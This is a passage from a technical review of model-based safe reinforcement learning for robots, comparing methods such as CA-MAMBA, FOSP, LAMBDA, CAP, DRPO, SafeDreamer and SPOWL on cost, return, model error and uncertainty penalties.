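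In a battle of eight marines against eight, where a more skilful team is also safer, much of CA-MAMBA's lower cost came from learning to fight well sooner. After 100,000 interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian still had the maximum cost of 8, CA-MAMBA with the weight on cost fixed at zero had a cost of 5.28, and the full method had 2.05.

The second benchmark has no such overlap between skill and safety. Several agents control the joints of one simulated robot, which earns reward for moving fast but incurs cost above a speed threshold. With two agents controlling a four-legged robot, CA-MAMBA accumulated a cost of about 23,000 over 1 million steps, while MACPO accumulated 93,000 over 10 million. CA-MAMBA's final reward was more than twice as high as MACPO's, but its cost per step was about 2.5 times higher. Over the first million steps alone, MACPO accumulated less cost, mainly because its robot had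 barely learned to move.

CA-MAMBA's cost averaged 23 per 1,000-step episode, below the limit of 25, but some episodes exceeded the limit, by about 14,500 units in total. Most of this excess occurred between 600,000 and 900,000 steps, while the multiplier was still rising. MACPO is also the weaker baseline here. After 10 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned almost as much reward as CA-MAMBA had after 1 million, and its final cost was only 1.4 per episode, so its total may have been much lower than MACPO's.

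### Starting from recorded data

A robot can also start from previously recorded data. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model and a policy on such data, then fine-tunes them on a new task with camera images. It freezes the first policy and trains a second one alongside it. At each step, each policy generates an action and the robot picks one at random, with a higher probability of picking the action that has the better balance of estimated reward and cost. The older policy can therefore guide the robot while the new one still performs poorly.

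In simulation, they compared FOSP with three other methods on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One was the planning version of SafeDreamer, which started without recorded data. The averages were:

| Method | Real steps in the final training phase | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSP | 0.5 million | 16.2 | 0.5 |
| SafeDreamer with planning | 0.5 million | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 10 million | 14.5 | 51.8 |
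| PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 7.5 | 27.7 |

FOSP's apparent 20-fold saving leaves out the interactions used to produce its recorded data. For each task, Cao and colleagues recorded 200 episodes each from a random policy, a safe policy and an unsafe one. They had trained the safe and unsafe policies for 1.5 million steps each. Including this training brings the total to about 3.5 million steps, roughly a third of the baselines' 10 million. The unsafe policy came from DreamerV3, which ignores cost and finished with 26 to 290 units of cost per episode in the same study. A fair estimate of FOSP's training harm would include that policy's violations, unless the recordings already existed for another purpose.

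The most practical test used a real robot arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles. An operator steered the arm through 200 recorded movements of 80 steps each, or 16,000 steps in all. Cao and colleagues trained FOSP on these recordings and then gave it three tasks with new obstacles or targets. They ran 20 tests per task before and after 40 fine-tuning updates:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
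|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 20% |

Over the three tasks, the number of tests with a collision fell from 32 to 14 out of 60. That is a large improvement from little real data, but the arm still hit something in almost a quarter of the tests. During fine-tuning, it collided in 40% to 45% of them.

### Tasks on which the model did not help

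LAMBDA's lower total cost on the Point push task had little value because LAMBDA failed to learn the task. Its return was 0.2 times that of unconstrained PPO, compared with 0.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 1.6 for Constrained Policy Optimization, which exceeded the cost limit. The box blocked LAMBDA's view but not that of the model-free methods, which used simulated lidar that passes through objects.

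Later methods overcame this problem. Cao and colleagues' experiments used front and rear cameras. On Point push, FOSP achieved a return of 13.2 and SafeDreamer's planner achieved 8.1, while Constrained Policy Optimization achieved 3.7 after 20 times as many steps.

The saving can also disappear when the kind of harm changes. The CA-MAMBA study repeated its StarCraft experiments on ten maps with a cost for allied units that moved too close together. With a tenth as many interactions as MACPO, CA-MAMBA had a higher win rate on nine maps but a lower cost on only four.

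### Planners also need few real steps

Policy learning is not the source of the saving, since planners don't need much more real experience. SafeDreamer's planner reached the results in the table above with half a million real steps. Cao and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer's policy learner, which trained on the recorded data first and then took half a million real steps. It averaged a return of 12.5 and a cost of 1.0, compared with 13.0 and 1.8 for the planner. The planner therefore earned a similar return with less data, but at a higher cost.

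SafeDreamer's planner uses a trained policy and critics, which may explain some of its efficiency. The robust cross-entropy planner of Liu and colleagues uses neither, yet it was avoiding most hazards within its first 10,000 real steps, though it received object coordinates instead of camera images.

The saving therefore comes from the model, which both kinds of method use. A policy-learning method may still perform better with the same data, as LAMBDA's policy did against a planner without critics. The clearer difference is that policy learning turns the model's predictions into a policy the robot can reuse.

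### The price in computation

LAMBDA took about 18 hours to train for a million steps on a single graphics processor. Most of that time was spent updating the networks, at about half a second per update. As et al. estimate that the Point robot could collect the million steps in about half an hour of real driving. One run of SMBPO took up to 72 hours.

A model may not be worth this computation if real steps are easy to collect, as they are in a simulator. In the battle of eight marines, CA-MAMBA needed about 16 hours for 100,000 interactions. MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 1 million in about 6 hours and 5 million in about 33, and after 5 million its safety cost was less than half of CA-MAMBA's. On a physical robot, the wear, damage and supervision involved in those extra 4.9 million interactions would be a far greater burden than the computing time.

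A learner does most of its computation before deployment, while a planner keeps computing for as long as the robot operates. Suppose a sampling planner takes 0.03 seconds to choose each action, as Younger's fastest planners did. Its computing time would match LAMBDA's 18 hours of training after about 2 million actions, or 60 hours of operation at ten actions per second. This ignores differences in hardware and the time needed to train the planner's model. On a robot that works every day, the planner would soon use more computing time than the learner, unless the task changed so often that engineers had to keep retraining the policy.

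## How model error endangers each kind, and what is done about it

A learned model reduces the number of steps needed in the real environment, but some of its predictions are wrong. These errors do more harm than their average size suggests, because they grow over a rollout and because planning and policy training both favour actions that look good only because of model error.

### How errors grow over a rollout

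Suppose a model's prediction of Point's position is off by at most 1 centimetre per step. The error after many steps also depends on the dynamics. If the gap between two nearby states can grow by a factor L at each step, the largest possible error after H steps, in centimetres, is

$$1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}$$

| L | After 15 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 15 cm | 30 cm |
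| 1.1 | 32 cm | 164 cm |

L is below 1 for a robot whose controller pulls it back towards a line, and above 1 for a balancing pole, because a small tilt leads to a larger one. The real error is usually smaller than these limits, unless every error points the same way.

Outside the training data, world models can also produce what Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, call unrealistic or hallucinated rollouts.

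### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose Point's planner compares five plans with a cost limit of 5:

| Plan | Return | Real cost | Predicted cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The errors average zero, so the model looks unbiased. But the planner accepts A, D and E and carries out A, which has the highest return and the most underestimated cost. With an exact model, it would have rejected A and chosen D, so this is an example of model exploitation. The large underestimate for A changes which plan the robot carries out, while the overestimates for B and C do no harm here because those plans really are unsafe.

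A wider search makes this more likely. Suppose every plan has a real cost of 10 and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A single plan has a 0.6% chance of a predicted cost below 5, but with 500 plans, the chance that at least one falls below 5 is 96%. In practice the effect is smaller, because similar plans tend to have similar errors.

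Policy learning also exploits model errors, because each update makes actions whose value the model overestimates more likely. LAMBDA makes 100 updates between real episodes. As and colleagues compare this exploitation to overfitting.

Tests of a model's average accuracy can miss the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a model's confidence can be well calibrated on average but not for the plans that a planner selects.

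### Randomness in the world and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because the model has too little data. Suppose an ensemble of five networks predicts Point's stopping distance on two floors. On a wet floor that Point has crossed many times, every network predicts 1 metre with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, because the wheels sometimes slip. On a carpet that Point has rarely crossed, the networks predict 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres.

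The total variance is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their means. It gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 metres on both floors. A few careful stops on the carpet would remove most of the uncertainty there, but more data would not stop the wheels slipping on the wet floor, so Point has to keep a greater distance there.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) criticises methods that plan for worst-case disturbances because they account for randomness in the world but not for uncertainty in the model itself. Ensembles can also miss model errors, because if all five networks learn the same mistake from the same data, their wrong predictions will agree.

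### How each kind is exposed

A planner can exploit errors in the model at every step, because it searches again each time for the most favourable prediction. But it also observes the real state after each action and starts its next search from there. Without these observations, a robot whose model error grows by 1 centimetre per step could end up 15 centimetres off course after 15 actions.

Each new observation corrects the plan's starting point but not the model. The prediction for the fifteenth step is still up to 15 centimetres off in every new plan, and if the model overestimates the braking force, the robot will brake too late each time. Replanning therefore helps most when the robot can still recover from the errors it detects.

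A policy learner bases its behaviour on predictions for many states. LAMBDA averages each policy update over rollouts from 1,600 starting states, so an error that makes left turns look too safe in some states and too dangerous in others largely cancels. But an error that recurs across many states becomes part of the policy. Wang and colleagues note that the policy can keep such a bias even when it no longer uses the model. New observations change only the policy's input, not its weights, so they don't correct the bias.

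The difference between planning and policy learning matters most after deployment. During training, a learner can correct its policy soon after new data improve the model. Once the policy's weights are fixed, it repeats the same mistake until engineers retrain it. A planner with a fixed model also repeats its mistakes, but if engineers correct the model, the planner uses the correction in its next action. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* describes a method that switches between a planner and a trained safe policy, partly to reduce the harm from an inaccurate model.

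### What theory establishes about training in imagination

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a limit on the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment:

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

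Here ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward and ε_dyn is the largest error in the predicted next state. L_f, L_r and L_π measure how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly.

With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.8, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.2, the limit multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by about 79. Reducing L_f to 0.5 lowers the dynamics multiplier to about 23. A smoother model therefore lowers the limit, provided the smoothing does not make its predictions much worse.

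The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, which excludes many robots. If two Point robots start a metre apart with the same heading and take the same action, they stay a metre apart, so L_f is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, L_π must then be below about 0.01, so the policy's action could barely change with the robot's position. Timor and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when these conditions are not met.

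The same limit holds for any cost that changes gradually with the state and action, because the theorem doesn't require the signal to be a reward. It does not hold for Safety Gym's 0/1 cost, because a tiny position error at the edge of a hazard can change the cost from 0 to 1.

Timor and colleagues checked the limit in 525 simulated cases, and it held in all of them. It was almost exact in a few, but the median limit was about 65 times the real difference. The limit is more reliable for identifying which errors matter than for predicting their size.

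They also measured how fast errors shrink with data, in an artificial task whose dynamics and reward came from random networks. With ten times as much data, the average squared error in the predicted reward fell by a factor of about nine, but the error in the predicted next state fell by only 22%. These figures depend on the task and the networks, but they suggest that dynamics errors can persist long after the reward predictions are good.

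They also show why more imagined rollouts can't make up for a bad model. They analyse how errors in the reward signal affect REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for updating policies. Independent random errors with a mean of zero leave the expected update unchanged, and the variance they add is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. A systematic error generally shifts the expected update, and adding rollouts doesn't remove the shift.

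A learned cost predictor's errors are mostly systematic in this sense. If the network fails to detect a vase in a dark corner, it will miss the vase in every rollout that reaches the corner. The analysis also assumes that the rollouts follow the true dynamics, so it leaves out errors that build up from step to step.

### Using less of the model where it is weak

One remedy is to vary how much a learner relies on imagined data from different regions. In *Trust The Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and Subhasish (2024) argue that because no model is equally accurate everywhere, designers should consider where it is accurate as well as how many steps it can predict. They therefore adapt the rollouts to the model's uncertainty. In *WIMLE*, Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) instead weight each imagined step by the model's confidence in it, so that uncertain steps affect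 the policy less.

Both methods aim for higher reward with fewer real steps. Their drawback for safety is that an uncertain step ending in a collision may be the one the policy needs to learn from. Methods designed for safety therefore tend to penalize actions for uncertainty.

### LAMBDA: the highest reward and the highest cost

LAMBDA assumes that the true dynamics lie somewhere within a set of plausible models. It looks for a policy with a high reward in the most favourable model and an acceptable cost in the least favourable one:

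$$\max_\pi\, \max_{\theta}\, J_R(\pi, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta'}\, J_C(\pi, \theta') \le d$$

θ and θ′ are the weights of two plausible models, which need not be the same. In practice, LAMBDA does the following at each update:

1. Draw five sets of weights for the world model. LAMBDA trains only one network, but records how its weights vary during training and samples from that variation. This takes less memory and computation than training a full ensemble.
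2. Use each of the five models to estimate the current policy's long-run reward and cost.
3. Keep the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates.
4. Train the policy and the critics on these two numbers.

Suppose Point's policy heads for a gap that the robot has never driven through. The five models predict rewards of 8, 10, 9, 14 and 9, and costs of 0, 1, 0, 2 and 7. Averaging would give a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, but LAMBDA uses the highest of each, 14 and 7. If the cost limit is 5, the predicted cost of 7 exceeds it and pushes the policy away from the gap. If the highest cost were 3, the reward of 14 would instead push the policy strongly toward the gap, and the real robot would collect data there.

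If one plausible model in ten predicts a collision, there is a 59% chance that none of LAMBDA's five sampled models predicts it. LAMBDA draws new samples at every update, so a danger missing from one update can appear in the next.

In experiments by As and colleagues, LAMBDA generally found safer policies with higher returns, and needed fewer samples, than a version that averaged over the five models. The averaging version also failed to solve the easier Point button task. These results support LAMBDA's combined treatment of reward and cost, but they don't show how much each part contributed, because the two versions differed in both.

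By comparison, robust cross-entropy planning pairs the worst predicted cost with an average reward, and SMBPO averages over its models in practice.

### CAP: a penalty on uncertainty

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the model's uncertainty to its predicted cost. Their method, CAP, requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d$$

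where u estimates the model's uncertainty about a step and κ is an adjustable weight. Suppose the total uncertainty is 6 for plan A in the earlier example, and 1 for plans D and E. The penalised costs are then:

| κ | A | D | E | Plan chosen | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | A | 12 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | A | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.5 | D | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 4 | E | 0 |
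| 4 | 27 | 8 | 6 | none | |

A weight of 0.5 gives the same choice as an exact model. The right weight depends on the task and on how good the model is, so CAP adjusts it after each real episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Here α is a step size. The rule has the same form as a Lagrange multiplier update, but J_C is the cost observed on the real robot, not the imagined cost that LAMBDA uses. CAP's weight therefore rises whenever the real cost exceeds the limit, whatever the model predicts.

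#### The tabular guarantee

For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the constraint reliable. They use

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s,a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s. The weight κ is fixed at γβ, where β is a bound on the long-run cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the penalised limit in the model then meets the ordinary limit in the real environment. Replacing the 4 with 4K extends the guarantee to all the policies computed over K training episodes.

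This penalty is usually too large to be practical. With 64 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 trials of every action in every state, u is about 0.09. If γ = 0.99 and the cost is at most 1 per step, β can be as high as 100, so the penalty can be almost 9 per step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty may leave no acceptable policy, so they adjust κ by experiment.

In tests on 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares each, the adjustable version never exceeded the cost limit during training and came close to the best possible return. Without a penalty, the agent eventually found the best policy but broke the limit most often along the way. These results support the adjustable weight but not the theorem, because the theorem uses a much larger penalty.

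#### Results inside a planner

In the grid worlds, CAP computes a complete policy. For simulated robots, it applies the penalty inside a constrained cross-entropy planner. Ma and colleagues tested this version on a two-legged cheetah with a speed limit and on a racing car, seen from above, that must never skid. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another model-free method:

| Task and method | Real steps | Return | Episode cost | Training episodes over the limit |
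|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (limit 152), CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 2 |
| Cheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| Cheetah, FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| Car (limit 0), CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| Car, FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

CAP almost eliminated violations on the cheetah, but the racing car still skidded in nearly half of its 200 training episodes. Much of CAP's advantage over the model-free methods comes from having a model, so the comparison with fixed values of κ better shows the penalty's effect. The same planner had high costs and many violations on both tasks with κ at 0 or 0.1, and it learned almost nothing with κ at 10.

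CAP's measure of uncertainty, u, is rougher than the theory suggests. For the cheetah, u is the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts, which formally measures randomness in the world rather than lack of data. For the car, u is the disagreement between networks.

### A certificate that accounts for uncertainty

LAMBDA and CAP limit an average cost. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* instead limits how unsafe the robot can get at any moment from each state onward. Its learner, DRPO, uses a number h that is positive when the robot violates a constraint and negative when it is safe. For Point, h could be minus the distance to the nearest hazard. The *reachability certificate* of a state and action is the highest discounted value of h from then on. If the certificate is zero or less, the robot never violates the constraint.

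Different models in the ensemble lead to different futures, so the certificate has a range of possible values. DRPO trains a network to predict their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and requires

$$\mu(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a) \le 0$$

If the values follow a normal distribution, k = 1 covers about 84% of them and k = 2 about 98%. Suppose μ is −0.3, meaning the robot is expected to stay about 30 centimetres clear. With k = 2, the action passes if σ is 0.1 but fails if σ is 0.2. As the model improves, σ falls and more actions pass.

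DRPO also trains a *shield policy* solely to minimize μ + kσ. The certificate assumes that the shield policy takes over after the action being tested, so it checks whether the robot could still be kept safe after that action. During training, the shield's action replaces any action that fails. In evaluation, DRPO tries mixtures of the original action and the shield's, and uses the passing mixture closest to the original.

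The paper compares DRPO with seven other methods on a cart with a pole, a simulated drone, and simplified versions of the Point and Car goal tasks. DRPO had the fewest training violations on all four, including fewer than SMBPO, though its return was sometimes slightly lower. Removing either the uncertainty term or the shield increased violations. In a test without the shield, raising k from −1 to 3 made the Car robot safer and hardly changed its return.

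DRPO learns a policy but, unlike LAMBDA, also checks safety at execution time. The certificate used in this check comes from the same model as the policy. If the ensemble wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe and its uncertainty σ is small, the check passes the action.

### MUARL: separate limits on cost and uncertainty

CAP adds cost and uncertainty together, so a plan with a low predicted cost can be very uncertain and still pass. MUARL, a 2026 planner from *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, constrains them separately. It uses path-integral planning and, in simplified form, scores each sampled sequence as

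$$R - \lambda_C\, C - \lambda_U\, U$$

where U is the model's uncertainty, and λ_C and λ_U are two Lagrange multipliers that adapt independently.

Sampling planners have to estimate uncertainty for hundreds of action sequences at every step, which is slow with a large ensemble. MUARL uses evidential learning, in which a single network outputs both a prediction and a measure of how much evidence supports it. One pass gives separate estimates of the uncertainty due to randomness and the uncertainty due to lack of data.

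In a navigation task with a simulated car, these estimates detected unfamiliar situations much better than an ensemble did. On Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, MUARL met the safety constraints more often and accumulated less cost than model-free and other model-based methods, and its task performance was competitive.

### What caution costs

A robot that avoids uncertain states collects no data there, so the states stay uncertain. Suppose the penalty for a step is κ/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has tried it, and κ = 1. A familiar route with n = 100 has a penalty of 0.1 per step, while a new corridor with n = 1 has a penalty of 1. The robot takes the familiar route, whose penalty falls to about 0.01 per step after 10,000 trips, but the corridor's penalty stays at 1 even if the corridor is short and safe. CAP's failure to learn with κ = 10 is an extreme case of this problem.

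To learn efficiently, a robot should seek the states that would teach it most, but in use it should avoid actions whose results it can't predict. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* uses one ensemble of neural networks for both purposes.

The methods above address this problem in different ways. CAP lowers κ whenever the real cost is below the limit, so the robot gradually tries less familiar actions. LAMBDA's high reward estimates lead it to explore unfamiliar places that look safe in every sampled model. SageDynX explores only where every plausible model allows a safe return, but needs stronger assumptions about the dynamics.

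Filters can also become less restrictive as the model improves. *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and Solowjow, 2026) trains a filter that keeps the robot away from both failures and regions where the model is highly uncertain, and a better model has fewer such regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses neural-network ensembles as the model in filters that plan ahead. Earlier filters of this type needed physical equations or Gaussian processes, which are hard to scale up.

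### When uncertainty is a poor guide to danger

All these penalties are based on the assumption that an uncertain prediction is more likely to hide a danger. This assumption failed in *Learning from World Feedback*, where penalising uncertainty about the dynamics raised a planner's collision rate from 26% to 34%. A model's predictions can be certain near a wall because the robot has often driven there, and uncertain in an open space it has never visited. A penalty could then steer the robot towards the wall.

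If each rate comes from 200 episodes, the number used elsewhere in the study, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the penalty did harm, and there is no sign that it helped. The paper instead recommends real-world signals, such as the robot's smallest lidar distance and the time to collision. These work for visible obstacles but can't warn of dangers the sensors don't detect.

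The study also found that four world models whose squared errors differed by up to a factor of two gave equivalent planning results. Wang and colleagues cite similar evidence that a model's one-step accuracy need not predict how well a robot performs with it. An error matters only if it changes which plan the planner selects or whether a plan passes the safety check.

Their survey identifies further risks in systems that keep learning. When a filter or shield replaces an action, the robot has to record the action it carried out. If it records the proposed action instead, the model might learn that driving toward a hazard is safe, because the recorded result came from braking.

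An attacker can also corrupt the training data. In one attack described in the survey, a rider was added to the input frames of driving videos but left out of the frames the model had to predict. The model learned to omit a visible rider from its forecasts. An ensemble trained on those videos might well agree on the omission, in which case a penalty on disagreement would give no warning.

Even updates that nobody has tampered with can cause harm, because a model's predictions can become less accurate for situations the robot no longer meets. A planner may then accept a plan it would have rejected before the update, even though its code and cost limit haven't changed. Wang and colleagues found that studies of this problem mostly measure whether agents still perform a task well, which doesn't show that they are still safe.

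## Combining planning with a learned policy, and comparisons on the same tasks

A robot can have both a planner and a trained policy, because both can use the same world model. Sharing a model also makes comparisons fairer, because differences in results may otherwise come from the models' predictions as well as from how the planner and the learner use them. Most of the evidence from tasks with a cost limit comes from two methods that share a model in this way, SafeDreamer and SPOWL.

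### SafeDreamer's three controllers

Huang and colleagues built SafeDreamer on DreamerV3, an algorithm that does not account for cost. They added cost predictions to its world model and paired the model with three alternative controllers. The world model has the same design for all three, but each controller collects its own training data, so the trained models are not identical.

The first controller, OSRP, plans at every step and scales each plan's predicted cost up to a full episode before comparing it with the limit. With a horizon H of 15 steps, an episode length L of 1,000 steps and a cost limit b of 25, it accepts only plans with a predicted cost below

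$$\frac{bH}{L} = \frac{25 \times 15}{1000} = 0.375$$

In the camera experiments b was 2, which lowers the threshold to 0.03.

Both thresholds rule out a plan with one certain unsafe step, so the choice of limit matters only for plans that look slightly risky. If the cost network predicts 0.02 for each of the 15 steps, the total of 0.3 passes the threshold set by a limit of 25 but fails the one set by a limit of 2.

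The rule is stricter than the CMDP it comes from. With a limit of 25, a CMDP would let Point spend ten steps crossing a hazard if it avoided hazards for the rest of the episode. OSRP does not track the cost so far and treats every 15 steps as if cost would accrue at the same rate for the whole episode, so Point may not cut across the corner of a hazard even after 900 safe steps.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that OSRP acts on a sequence that passes. When too few sequences pass, OSRP uses those with the lowest predicted cost, however high that cost is. At the end of the search, it draws a new sequence from the final distribution and carries out the first action without checking whether the sequence passes.

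OSRP-Lag ranks the accepted plans by return minus λ times long-run cost. Suppose it has accepted plan A, with a return of 10 and a long-run cost of 30, and plan B, with a return of 9 and a long-run cost of 5. With λ = 0, the planner chooses A. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 7 and 8.5, so it chooses B. The multiplier λ starts at zero and changes with the cost of each real episode. Huang and colleagues cap it at 0.1.

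BSRP-Lag, the learner, trains its policy with an augmented Lagrangian, as LAMBDA does. Its multiplier depends on imagined cost, while OSRP-Lag's depends on real cost. The two controllers therefore differ in their multipliers as well as in planning and rejection, and any of these differences could explain a gap in their results.

### What the SafeDreamer experiments measured

Huang and colleagues compared the controllers with earlier model-based methods on five camera tasks, with five runs per method and 2 million training steps. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower safety cost.

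That figure compares two learners, so it doesn't show that learning is safer than planning. LAMBDA also uses the first version of the Dreamer world model, while SafeDreamer uses the third. Huang and colleagues also ran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2 instead of its original 25. Their other tests suggest that the world model strongly affects cost. When they stopped training it to reconstruct the camera images, cost did not fall on the easier Point goal task. On the harder Point goal task, a larger latent state reduced cost further.

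All three controllers approached zero cost on the camera tasks, so the interesting differences are in reward and caution:

| Task | Measured result | Explanation from Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Easier Point button, with moving gremlins | OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag | Planning may let the robot predict changes in real time |
| Easier Point push | BSRP-Lag learned to wedge Point's head into the box; both planners had difficulty finding this trick | The planned sequences may be too short and too few |
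| Harder Point goal | OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP | OSRP-Lag estimates later cost with a critic |

The explanations are plausible but untested. On the button task, BSRP-Lag might have earned less because its multiplier made it too cautious, a cause unrelated to the gremlins' movement. Running both controllers with the gremlins frozen would help settle this. If OSRP kept its lead, predicting movement could not be the reason. On the push task, giving the planners more and longer sequences would test the other explanation.

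The learner can also cope with moving obstacles. In the MetaDrive traffic simulator, BSRP-Lag reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average cost of 2.2. It stopped when traffic ahead was dense and drove on when it thinned. The tests used the same road as the training, but the other vehicles started in different places.

Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag in two racing simulations. In one, each step with a skidding wheel added a cost of 1. DreamerV3's cost was 580 per episode, while BSRP-Lag's was only 0.04, with less than 2% less reward. On a Formula One track with barriers, BSRP-Lag cut the cost from 56 to 0.4 but earned about a fifth less reward.

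### SPOWL: a planner that has to beat a safe policy

In SafeDreamer, the designer chooses one controller. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* presents SPOWL, which runs a planner and a policy together and decides between them at every step. The policy trains with an augmented Lagrangian and a very low limit of 0.1 on its long-run cost. At execution time, SPOWL works as follows:

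1. Roll the policy through the world model several times, for three steps each, and add the critics' estimates of later reward and cost.
2. Take the average return and average cost of these rollouts as the standard to beat.
3. Sample other action sequences and keep those with at least the average return and at most the average cost. If more than k qualify, keep the k with the highest return. If none does, keep the policy's own sequences.
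4. Sample again near the sequences kept, and repeat.
5. Use the critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's action. Carry out the planned action only if its estimated reward is at least as high and its estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise, carry out the policy's action.

Suppose the policy's rollouts have an average return of 6 and an average cost of 2, and the search samples four sequences:

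| Sequence | Return | Cost | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | no, too costly |
| B | 8 | 1.5 | yes |
| C | 6.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| D | 5 | 0 | no, return too low |

D is the safest of the four, but SPOWL rejects it because it earns less than the policy does.

The standard is relative, which is both the method's strength and its main weakness. If the policy is heading into a hazard with an estimated cost of 18, a plan with an estimated cost of 17 passes. The last check doesn't remove this problem, since it also compares the plan only with the policy. It also relies on the cost critic used to train the policy, so an error in the critic can affect both the policy and the check.

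#### Fixed and adaptive limits

The paper tested whether a relative standard helps by replacing it with fixed limits. One set of planners included the cost critic's estimate and had limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25. Early in training the policy was unsafe, so the critic predicted high costs and the planner could accept very few plans. Return began to rise only after the estimates had fallen below the limit. With low limits the robot barely explored, and with higher ones violations rose steeply.

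Another set of planners counted only the cost predicted within the three-step horizon, with limits of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. These learned to earn reward sooner but needed extremely small limits to stay safe, and at those limits they earned much less. A limit of 1 allows one unsafe step in every three, or about 70 in a 200-step episode. SafeDreamer's scaling rule would avoid setting the limit this loosely. For a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, it would allow a three-step plan a predicted cost of only 0.075.

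The adaptive standard avoids the early deadlock because it starts loose and tightens as the policy becomes safer. In the paper's tests, it balanced exploration and safety better than the fixed limits. However, it allows violations early in training, which the paper lists as a limitation.

#### Planner, policy or both

The paper also compared SPOWL with a version that always used the policy and another that always used the plan. In the full method, more than 60% of actions came from the planner, but the value of planning depended on the task:

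- On the easier Point goal task, planning earned more reward, because the world model could learn the simple dynamics quickly. Its cost predictions improved more slowly, because unsafe steps were rare in the data.
- On the easier Point push task, planning helped the robot avoid leaving the box in a place that would later force it into a hazard. The full method did much better than either version alone.
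- On the Doggo goal task, the policy learned faster and the planner caught up only near the end of training. The planner had the lower cost rate at first, but mainly because the four-legged robot could hardly move in a chosen direction.

The push result seems to conflict with SafeDreamer's, where the learner did better than the planners on the same task. The difference may come from how the searches start. SPOWL's planner gets proposals from its trained policy, so it can use a precise manoeuvre the policy has already learned. SafeDreamer's planner can take 25 proposals from a policy trained for reward, but it took none in the camera tasks. SPOWL also received sensor readings instead of images.

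#### SPOWL against SafeDreamer

The two methods also met directly, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with sensor readings as input. After 5 million steps, the results were:

| Task | Return, SPOWL | Return, SafeDreamer | Episode cost, SPOWL | Episode cost, SafeDreamer | Unsafe training steps per 1,000, SPOWL | Unsafe training steps per 1,000, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal, easier | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
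| Point goal, harder | 13.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Point push | 18.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
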